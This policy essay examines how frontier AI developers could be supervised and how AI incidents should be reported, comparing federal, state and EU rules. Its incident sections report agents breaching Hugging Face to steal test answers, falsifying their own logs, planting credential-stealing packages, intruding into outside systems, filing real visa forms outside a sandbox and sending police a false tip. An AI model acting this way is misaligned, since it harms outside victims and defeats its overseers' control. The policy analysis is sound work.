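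Five invented companies show how much depends on the choice of test.

| Invented company | Large developer under state law? | FRONTIER Act tier | Over $1 billion a year on AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer: $30 billion revenue, $20 billion spending a year | Yes | Top | Yes |
| Laboratory with a frontier model but no products: no revenue, $4 billion spending a year | No | Lowest | Yes |
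| Retailer that trained one frontier model: $100 billion revenue, $200 million AI spending a year | Yes | Lowest | No |
| Start-up whose efficient model stays under 10^26: $100 million revenue, $300 million spending a year | No | None | No |
| Software company whose agents use another firm's smaller open-weight model: $2 billion revenue, $100 million AI spending a year | No | None | No |

The laboratory without products is the most worrying of these. It spends $12 billion in three years, more than the top tier requires, but stays in the lowest tier because it sells nothing. Such a company might use its models only for its own research, out of public view. Legislators could fix this by making either the revenue or the spending enough to qualify, as Anthropic's framework does.

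A company might also split itself up to stay below a financial threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law have long had ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. The FRONTIER Act adds together the money of affiliated companies, but it defines them only as companies linked through an intermediary. Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, which is presumably a drafting mistake.

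The Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, objects that frontier rules leave out open models and widely used agents, like those of the last company in the table. A faulty agent that took $25 from each of 50 million users would cause $1.25 billion in losses, more than the $1 billion in damage that the bill counts as catastrophic. The bill would still not apply if the agent's underlying model was below the compute threshold.

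One way to include these products would be to count users. The European Union's Digital Services Act does this for online platforms, with the heaviest duties for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. But a frontier supervisor that took on every popular agent would soon have too much to do, so it makes more sense to give these products lighter duties or a different supervisor. To cover the rare small company with a dangerous model, the supervisor could be allowed to designate individual companies. Thomas proposes such a power for entrants that have plainly arranged their business to escape the rules.

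The bill is still far from becoming law. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no further action by 9 September. In November Amodei was still urging Congress to legislate.

### A government office

The most direct way to supervise these companies is to give the job to public officials. The FRONTIER Act would give it to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the officer's rulemaking power as narrow, but the workload would be heavy. Within 180 days of the bill's passage, the officer would have to write minimum standards for developers' safety plans, rules for licensing outside assessors, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model is substantial.

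*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates this post in a single line of its definitions. The bill also provides no budget for it. The registration fees may cover only the cost of registration, so Congress would have to fund the rest every year.

The bill also doesn't mention the government's existing testing centre, although it is already in the Commerce Department. The centre was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a similar centre in law within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under a different under secretary. If both became law, one official would write the rules and another would oversee the testers. Thomas would avoid this by building the supervisor around the centre's testing staff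 and moving them out of NIST, which sets standards but does not regulate.

A government office can enforce its rules against foreign developers only in part. The bill applies to any developer in "interstate or foreign commerce", which on paper includes a Chinese company with American customers, but a US court would struggle to collect a fine from a company without American staff or assets. For open-weight models, the duties fall on the developer that publishes the weights. The bill doesn't make clear whether a small company that downloads and retrains such a model also becomes a frontier developer. The company might, because the bill's definition of a frontier model adds the computing power of the original training run to that of any later fine-tuning.

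### An industry body under government control

In April 2026 Mark Thomas, a recent Harvard law graduate who has worked in the White House budget office, proposed a self-regulatory organisation for AI based on FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers. In June Google published its own version, which it called a FARO. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision and said he wanted it running before the end of the year. Days later Bloomberg reported that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan.

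Thomas complains that these proposals leave out most of the institutional detail, and tries to supply it. Under Thomas's plan, every company with a model above 10^26 operations would have to join the body. The members would elect industry governors to the board, but independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. FINRA's board, by comparison, has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A new independent governor would need the support of majorities of both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors, and the government supervisor could veto the choice.

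The organisation's staff would write rules and examine companies. Models would have to pass its safety tests before deployment, even for internal use, so the organisation would issue licences as well as supervise. No rule could take effect until the government supervisor approved it. If the organisation failed to write a rule the supervisor had requested, the supervisor could write its own. A company could appeal against a penalty to the board, then to the supervisor, and finally to a federal court.

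Foreign companies would have to follow the rules but couldn't vote on them. Since the regulator has little power over a developer in China, Thomas would regulate the companies that bring its models to American customers. Cloud hosts, resellers and deployers could offer a foreign closed model only if the organisation had certified it. The government supervisor would keep a register of open-weight models that had passed tests at public expense. Companies could deploy only the open-weight models on that register, and would have to declare that they hadn't weakened the safeguards. A determined individual could evade these rules, but Thomas argues that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk.

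This is the most complete answer to the problem of foreign and open-weight models among the proposals here, but a government agency could use it just as well. So the case for an industry body has to rest on its expertise, speed and independence. Thomas says its members can write better rules faster than officials can, and will want their rivals examined. That seems plausible for FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms with conflicting interests. Frontier AI has perhaps five to ten firms, which might easily agree to be lenient with one another. Under the board's selection rule, a majority of the industry governors could also block any independent candidate they thought too strict. Thomas sees their approval as a way to find people the industry respects.

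### Licensed private assessors

The FRONTIER Act would assign much of the detailed work to independent verification organisations, which are private assessors licensed by the Under Secretary. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could license the applicant only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

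The assessor would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and recommend corrections, but it couldn't order the developer to make them. It would judge a model by whether its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, so it would have to guess at the benefits as well as the risks.

The developer would choose and pay its assessor, which would give an assessor that wants to keep its customer a reason to be lenient. The problem would be unusually bad in such a small market. If five developers are in the top tier and three assessors have licences, each assessor will have one or two customers, and losing one could put it out of business. The bill would require assessors to disclose their funding, and a government auditor would report every year on their independence. An assessor would also lose its licence if models it had approved had inadequate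 safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix. This penalty is a strong incentive, but it applies only after somebody discovers the failure. It would be safer for the regulator to assign the assessors and pay them from a common fund.

The bill protects an assessor from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing its licence is almost the only penalty it needs to fear. Without that protection, probably few companies would take on the work.

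The bill also makes it easy for the government to keep this part of the law from taking effect. Developers must hire an assessor within a year of the day the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on a client, so the duty never begins if the Under Secretary doesn't license anyone.

### Regulators that already exist

Banks, hospitals and airlines have regulators, which keep their authority when a company starts using AI. State bank examiners, for example, have begun asking banks about their use of AI. These regulators already have staff, budgets and legal powers, while every other body discussed here needs a new law.

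Sector regulators can deal with foreign and open-weight models simply by supervising the companies that use them. If a bank downloads a Chinese model, its supervisor can ask how the bank tested the model and order the bank to stop using it, without having to find the developer. These regulators could also cover widely used agents that fall outside frontier rules when those agents make payments or give medical advice. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate deployers and users, provided they put no duties on how developers build, test or release models.

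A bank regulator does not supervise AI developers, so it would learn nothing about their unreleased models. If the same fault affected a bank, a hospital and a power company, three regulators might each see only one odd incident. Most sector regulators also lack staff who understand frontier models. They can supervise how companies in their sectors use AI, but another body has to supervise its development.

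| Body | Who chooses its leaders | Who pays | Who can overrule it | Foreign and open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government office in the FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Taxpayers, plus fees for the cost of registration | Secretary of Commerce and courts | Covers foreign sellers on paper, and developers that publish weights |
| Thomas's industry body | Industry and independent governors, with a government veto | Companies that supply computing power | Government supervisor, then courts | Hosts and deployers may offer only approved models |
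| Licensed assessors | Their owners | The developer they assess | The government can order a new assessment or revoke a licence | Only if the developer is in the top tier |
| Existing sector regulators | Usually a president, governor or legislature | Industry fees or taxes | Courts and legislatures | Through the company that uses the model |

The last two bodies can't do the job alone, so the main choice is between a government office and an industry body. Much of the argument over which to choose concerns pay and politics.

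### What supervision would cost

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, far more than a civil servant earns. Congress could let an agency pay that much, but he says that in practice it doesn't write such laws and allows this freedom only to self-regulatory organisations.

The total would be small, however, compared with the developers' revenue. Suppose a supervisor had 15 people for each of five developers. These 75 people would cost $37.5 million a year at $0.5 million each, or $75 million at $1 million each. A developer that only just reached the top tier of the FRONTIER Act would have revenue of about $1.7 billion a year, so five of them would have about $8.3 billion. Staff would cost between 0.45 and 0.9 per cent of that. Offices, secure computers and testing might double the bill, but it would still be less than 2 per cent. The leading developers earn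 far more than the minimum, so the actual percentage would be smaller.

At an ordinary federal salary of up to about $200,000, the same 75 people would cost no more than about $15 million. The $60 million difference is trivial for this industry, so the obstacle is political. Members of Congress would have to defend paying an official $1 million when the president earns $400,000. A salary of $500,000 might be easier to defend, but a supervisor that paid half the market rate would have to rely on people who wanted the work for reasons other than pay.

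How the regulator divides the cost matters more than the total. An equal split of the $75 million would charge each developer $15 million. That is less than 1 per cent of revenue for a company at the bottom of the top tier, but about 90 per cent for one at the bottom of the middle tier, whose revenue may be only $17 million a year. Charging in proportion to spending would be fairer. Thomas prefers a levy on the companies that supply computing power, which would pass it on to all their customers. The levy would then cover foreign and open-weight models running on American machines, and no single developer could threaten the regulator's income. But customers who rent computers for other purposes, such as a university studying the climate, would also help pay for supervising companies like OpenAI.

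A levy also protects a supervisor from budget cuts by a Congress that wants to weaken it. Thomas would write upper and lower limits for the levy into the law. The supervising agency would still approve the organisation's budget every year, which gives the government a similar but lesser power to weaken the organisation.

### Keeping politics at a distance

For decades, American lawmakers who wanted to protect a regulator from the White House made it an independent agency, whose leaders the president could dismiss only for reasons such as neglect or misconduct. The Supreme Court ended this protection in 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Since the president can now remove these leaders at will, Thomas concludes that formal independence is no longer a reason to choose the SEC over the Commerce Department. He thinks the choice should depend on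 expertise, which the SEC lacks in testing models for cyber and biological threats.

The testing centre shows how informal political control can be. It is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, and by November it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, revealed that officials at the centre had been reporting informally to a White House office after being asked to. Such reporting may be harmless, since a president needs to know about dangerous models. But the same White House had already pressed OpenAI to limit a release, and a developer that fears political favouritism will be less open with the testers.

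An administration can shut down a body that investigates accidents. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, studied major hacking incidents and published a harsh report on Microsoft in 2024. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. President Biden had created the board by executive order, so the new administration could get rid of it without a vote in Congress. A statute would have made this harder, though an administration can still leave positions unfilled.

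Thomas would rely on the industry body's board for independence. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. This would help, but the government supervisor could still veto new members, refuse to approve rules and hold back the budget. The courts might also reject the arrangement. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down limits on removing members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors, even though Congress had set it up as a private corporation. The SEC appointed those members, whereas Thomas's board would mostly choose its own. But the law would have to name the first independent governors or create a committee to select them, which could give a challenger an argument against the arrangement.

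The FRONTIER Act gives its main official no such protection. The Secretary of Commerce, who serves at the president's pleasure, would appoint the Under Secretary and personally hold the power to suspend a model. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before using that power but could ignore the advice.

The bill does share some power with officials whom the president cannot dismiss. State attorneys general, most of whom are elected, could opt in to receive the developers' incident reports and the assessors' findings, and could sue a developer that broke the rules, even if the federal office stopped enforcing them. But the US Attorney General could stop a state's case by suing over the same violations, and the state could resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without deciding it. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore protect it by suing first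 and settling for very little.

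## Getting incidents reported and investigated

A supervisor finds out about many problems only because somebody reports them. A reporting law has to specify who must report which events, how soon and in how much detail. It also has to specify whether officials and courts can use a report against the company that filed it, and who investigates afterwards. California and the European Union already had such laws when AI agents began breaking into other organisations' computers in 2026, but neither law clearly required anyone to report the break-ins.

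### The incidents of 2026

The best-documented case is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in which OpenAI's agents tried to steal the answers to an internal cybersecurity test. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could coordinate, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face's servers.

In May, OpenAI's agents had already flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an essay from a legal research institute, describes this case and the breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The four break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models began with a configuration mistake. Anthropic had told the models that they were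 in a simulation, but the test was connected to the real internet.

Two other Anthropic incidents involved no hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. In July another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October.

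The public learned of these events from outside researchers, government testers, the companies that were breached and the AI developers themselves, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research institute GovAI. In several of these cases, the developer could probably have kept quiet.

### Which events count

California's SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Theft of a frontier model's weights and loss of control of a model each count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts too, but the law defines such a risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".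 *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this definition with those in other laws.

On 10 August an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". The agents had hurt nobody, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The breach comes closer to meeting the deception clause, because the agents had falsified their logs. The clause exempts deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI's test was about hacking. Whether the clause applies therefore depends on whether the false logs showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and LawAI argues that no developer can judge that with confidence. A company that is unsure whether it must report an incident will usually decide that it need not.

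Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the breach. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. New York's RAISE Act then copied California's definition, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* gives similar wording for Illinois, so a theft of weights that injures nobody falls outside all three definitions.

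The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, drops the condition that someone be killed or injured. A developer would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of the model. This is a big improvement, but the bill doesn't define loss of control. One developer might apply the term to an agent that ignores an instruction, and another only to an agent that nobody can shut down.

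In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular purpose and never adapted it to general-purpose models. LawAI explains that "property" seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, a developer would not have to report an attack that compromised servers without physically damaging them.

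The Commission's guidelines avoid the problem by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. So does the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed and which developers can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the act. Neither document binds a court. LawAI still finds the broad reading persuasive, partly because the guidelines mention a model that copies out its own weights, so the model can be the attacker as well as the target.

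OpenAI notified the AI Office about Hugging Face but did not report the RubyGems attack, and it has not said whether it reported the Australian breach. The RubyGems attack may have been less serious, but only OpenAI was in a position to judge that.

The EU rules also apply mainly to models on the European market, while the model most responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release. LawAI argues that OpenAI still had to report the breach, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part and OpenAI released that model publicly on 9 July, while the incident was under way. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a decent argument for not reporting it.

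Several people have proposed better definitions. OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the proposal's narrow wording, which covers conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face breach but not the visa applications or the police tip, because neither model had to bypass any security controls.

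LawAI would instead list events that a developer can observe: unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model circumventing its developer's controls, a cyberattack by a model acting alone, and disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers would have to report each event whether or not it caused harm. The Office of Emergency Services could add categories by regulation. Listing observable events is probably the best approach, because engineers can tell whether an agent left its test environment much more easily than they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

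Federal agencies have defined incidents still more broadly, though only in voluntary guidance. In October 2026 NIST, the federal standards institute, worked with the National Security Agency and the government's main cybersecurity agency to define a "control incident". An agent causes one when it takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Hoefer thinks the visa applications fit this definition well. The guidance excludes cases in which an attacker directed the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page. This exclusion helps researchers study why models misbehave, but a law should cover cases with and without an attacker, because the victim suffers the same harm and the developer may not know at first which kind it is.

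The guidance also covers near misses, and GovAI and LawAI both want mandatory reporting of them. A near miss harms nobody but may reveal the same weakness as a disaster. But if a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and one in 100,000 gets past a control without doing harm, it will have ten near misses a day, or 3,650 a year. A small office couldn't read that many reports properly. It would make more sense to require an individual report when serious harm was a real possibility, and a monthly count with short descriptions for the rest.

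### Who has to report

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report incidents only if they involve a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law only encourages reports about smaller models. LawAI notes that public data do not show whether OpenAI's internal model was above the threshold. The false police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which might also be below it. LawAI would therefore require a frontier developer to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, including those still in training. This would also avoid disputes about training compute during an emergency.

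Developers cannot report incidents they never hear about. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, medicines, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that several kinds of people often have different information about the same incident. One study estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife were reported to the Federal Aviation Administration. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic service employees supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the database and added details to another 7 per cent.

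Reports about pesticides come from an even wider range of sources, including farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and state governments. In this respect, AI is probably more like pesticides than aviation, because harm can occur far from the company that made the product. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. That study covered failures in the service itself, which engineers watch closely, so monitors would probably miss a larger share of harm to outsiders.

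California accepts reports from the public through a confidential portal, linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Deployers can use it too, but SB 53 does not require them to report anything. If a bank's AI assistant sent money to the wrong customers, the bank might tell the developer, which might decide that the bank was at fault and not report the incident. A law could prevent this by requiring deployers to report serious incidents to both the regulator and the developer.

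SB 53's reporting section also doesn't require a developer to tell the victim. This omission is strange, because a company that knows an agent has been in its servers can change its passwords and look for damage. The Philadelphia police complained about this kind of delay in notification. A victim that knows about the incident could also file its own report, which would give the regulator another way to learn of it.

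Employees are another source of incident reports, and sometimes the only one. SB 53 requires large developers to set up channels for whistleblowers and forbids retaliation. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* says whistleblowers can sue a company that violates their rights and recover their legal fees. But the main protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who happened to notice odd network traffic might not qualify. New York's law has no whistleblower protection, according to CSIS.

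These gaps matter more in California because nobody there checks systematically whether developers obey. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". A lack of reports could mean that there were no reportable incidents, or that companies had missed or hidden them. Drug regulators face the same uncertainty because doctors do not report most side effects.

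### How soon

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act both allow 72 hours, but the FRONTIER Act allows only 24 hours for telling law enforcement about an imminent risk to life. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to report "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets deadlines by severity: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

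The table applies these rules to the 2026 incidents, assuming that every model involved was large enough for the law to cover. New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027 and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill, so their columns show what each would have required.

| Incident | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | No report due, according to state officials | Probably none due, since the definition is the same | Probably due within 72 hours, as loss of control | Due within 5 days on the Commission's reading, and OpenAI did notify |
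| Claude models enter outside systems during tests | None due | None due | Unclear, 72 hours if it counts as loss of control | Due within 5 days if the breach was serious and the model was on the EU market |
| Claude model sends police a false tip | None due | None due | Unclear, 72 hours if it counts as loss of control | Probably none due |
| Claude model files 20 visa applications | None due | None due | Unclear, 72 hours if it counts as loss of control | Probably none due |

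For these incidents, the results in the state columns depended entirely on how the laws defined a reportable incident. They would be the same with a deadline of 15 minutes instead of 15 days, though legislators have argued a good deal about deadlines.

Even when an incident qualifies, the time taken to discover it may matter more than the reporting deadline. Suppose the false police tip went out on 15 July and Anthropic found it on 25 September, 72 days later. With a 15-day deadline, the report could arrive as late as day 87. A 72-hour deadline would bring that forward to day 75, cutting the delay by only about a seventh, whereas finding the tip within a week would have cut most of it.

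A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company a reason not to look hard for incidents. Under SB 53, OpenAI could argue that it had discovered nothing in May, when its engineers noticed the unauthorised traffic but did not yet understand it. The FRONTIER Act's deadline starts when the developer learns enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. That requires less than certainty, but it still doesn't oblige anyone to follow up a strange log entry. LawAI would add a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which would let an official ask why nobody had followed up the traffic.

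If the deadline is very short, engineers who are trying to contain an attack have to stop and write to the government, and early accounts are often wrong. The usual solution is to ask for very little at first. A developer could send a few lines within 72 hours and a full account some weeks later.

### What the report should contain

SB 53 requires an incident report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the statute's text as reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack. That might be enough for a first notice, but the law requires nothing further. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. According to LawAI, the law also doesn't let the state demand a follow-up or a technical investigation.

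Large developers must also send California summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries could reveal problems that the incident definition misses. But the duty covers only assessments a company chooses to make, so it can reduce what the state learns by assessing less. LawAI proposes replacing the summaries with quarterly reports on each type of catastrophic risk, plus an update within 24 hours if a risk rises well above the level last reported.

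The FRONTIER Act's list of what a report must contain is similarly short, but the Under Secretary can add to it by regulation. The EU code calls for interim reports until an incident is resolved and a final report afterward. The EU approach is better because the cause of an incident is usually what other developers most need to know and what takes longest to find out.

GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways to tell which agent did what. The Hugging Face breach shows why this is needed, because investigators had to sort out the actions of hundreds of agents, some of which had falsified their own records. Under the October federal guidance, which is voluntary, developers should keep logs that agents cannot tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, write an after-action report and strengthen the controls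 before restarting the system. LawAI proposes requiring developers to preserve the evidence for five years.

A full incident report should identify the model and its version, the tools and permissions it had, the safeguards that were running, and when each safeguard worked or failed. It should also give the dates when the incident started, when someone first noticed something odd, and when the company understood what had happened. Companies will be most reluctant to share these dates, because they show how long the company took to notice and understand the problem.

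California keeps the reports confidential. Officials may pass them to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary without names. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed description of an unfixed weakness would help an attacker. But the annual summary would reach other developers exposed to the same failure much too late, and LawAI points out that the state may not share a report with them.

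*Congress moves at tech pace* warns that the FRONTIER Act does not tie its override of state reporting laws to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the federal reporting rules, the override could survive, leaving developers with no duty to report to either level of government.

### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

A plane crash in 1974 showed the danger of keeping such warnings private. That December, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

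The FAA responded by inviting pilots, controllers and other aviation workers to report unsafe situations, including those they had caused. Few people will confess to the agency that can suspend their licence, so in 1976 the FAA gave the job of collecting reports to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone in aviation. NASA's analysts can call the reporter to ask questions. They then send back the part of the form with the reporter's name, stamped with the date, and keep only an anonymous account. If they spot an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA and others who can fix it.

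The pilot keeps the stamped slip as proof. If the FAA later learns of the violation from another source, it can still record it, but it will generally not fine or suspend a pilot who reported to NASA within ten days. This protection covers only inadvertent violations. It excludes accidents, crimes such as flying drunk, and anyone the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

According to Wei and Heim, the FAA now runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including flight attendants, mechanics and its own staff. It also has a scheme for companies, under which an airline that discloses a violation before the agency discovers it can usually avoid a civil penalty, provided the violation was inadvertent, the airline stopped it immediately, and the FAA accepts its plan to prevent another.

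Nobody knows precisely how many accidents aviation's reporting system has prevented. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but airlines have also gained better engines, simulators and cockpit warning systems in that time. Voluntary reports don't show how often a problem occurs, since people choose whether to send them. But the system does show that people will report their own errors in large numbers if the terms are right, and that a regulator can offer those terms without giving up its power to punish serious misconduct.

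### Safe harbours

Aviation offers a safe harbour, a promise that people who report under stated conditions will avoid some or all of the usual legal consequences. AI developers have an obvious reason to want one because, as Hoefer observes, a frank report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and a prosecutor or an injured customer would look for the same facts. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed liability safe harbours for this reason, and GovAI recommends piloting them.

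The White House has put more emphasis on the duty to report. In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and other incidents, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for this. An official who needs to warn other agencies within hours has good reason to demand immediate disclosure. But until a developer's lawyers know who may read the report and what it may be used for, they will probably advise the company to write as little as possible.

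To see how much protection a safe harbour would have to offer, suppose an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers if it became public. Suppose also that if the developer says nothing, there is a 10 per cent chance that outsiders will find out, in which case it pays the $20 million plus a $1 million penalty, the maximum for a violation of SB 53. Silence then costs $2.1 million on average, while reporting costs $20 million. A safe harbour would have to remove about 90 per cent of the cost of reporting to make it the cheaper choice. Waiving the state's penalty wouldn't help, because a company that reports on time doesn't owe one.

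The regulator can also make hiding an incident more expensive. The FRONTIER Act allows a penalty of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, so hiding an incident for 30 days could cost $30 million. If whistleblowers, victims and inspectors also raised the chance of discovery to 50 per cent, hiding it would cost an average of $25 million. The developer would then do better to report, even without a safe harbour. Companies also care about their reputations and their staff, and some disclose incidents that no law covers, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but a law has to work for companies that would not disclose voluntarily.

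The main objection to safe harbours is that they can excuse misconduct. A pilot who reports a mistake was usually endangered by it too and so has a strong reason not to repeat it, whereas a developer can profit from the practice that caused an incident while strangers bear the harm. If reporting an incident cancelled its liability, a company might knowingly take a risk, report the harm that resulted, and continue as before. Protection from private lawsuits would also deny victims compensation in exchange for information that benefits everybody else.

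Wei and Heim found that few incident reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. People report more candidly when their reports are confidential and they are treated leniently, but a regulator needs names and evidence to punish wrongdoing. Wei and Heim suggest a separate system for each goal. For AI, this could mean requiring serious incidents to be reported to the regulator, while near misses could be reported voluntarily and confidentially to a body with no power to issue fines.

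The protection could also be much narrower than immunity, with victims keeping their right to sue. A law could stop regulators and plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from the company's logs, emails and staff. It could waive fines for an honest mistake that the company reported promptly and fixed, but not for recklessness, concealment or a repeat of the same failure. Individual engineers should get stronger protection than their employer, since they have more to lose and less to gain from hiding a problem.

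act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests that the EU's AI Office could go further by treating developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and focusing on monitoring them rather than imposing sanctions. Victims would lose nothing under this approach, but the office would need other sources of information to check that a developer had reported every incident.

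### Who investigates

Companies report incidents as they see them, and they may be wrong or have something to hide. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Much of what the public knows about how the agents behaved comes from their work. But OpenAI set limits on the investigation. Mission Local reports that the two organisations could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

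OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders investigate when no law required it, but these limits excluded the questions that matter most to a supervisor. If engineers saw warning signs in May and carried on, part of the failure lies in how the company makes decisions, which better software won't fix. Members of Congress have demanded OpenAI's records with little success. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation, which can go further than a voluntary one. But an attorney general mainly asks whether a company broke the law, and a company can lose control of its agents without breaking it.

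The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, can subpoena records and testimony, so airlines cannot choose what its investigators look at. It is separate from the aviation regulator, the FAA, partly because the FAA's own mistakes may have contributed to a crash. The board determines the probable cause, publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. The law keeps its report out of lawsuits for damages, though lawyers may still use the underlying facts. This lets investigators concentrate on causes and leaves blame to the courts and the FAA.

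The board also gets expertise it lacks by inviting the manufacturer, the airline and others to contribute technical staff, but it excludes their lawyers and insurers and writes the conclusions itself. An AI investigator would need something similar, because few people outside a developer understand its internal systems. These experts could steer the inquiry towards explanations that suit their employer. In aviation, the airline and the manufacturer often have opposite interests and can correct each other. An AI developer whose model misbehaves on its own servers has no such counterpart, so the investigator would need to bring in engineers from elsewhere.

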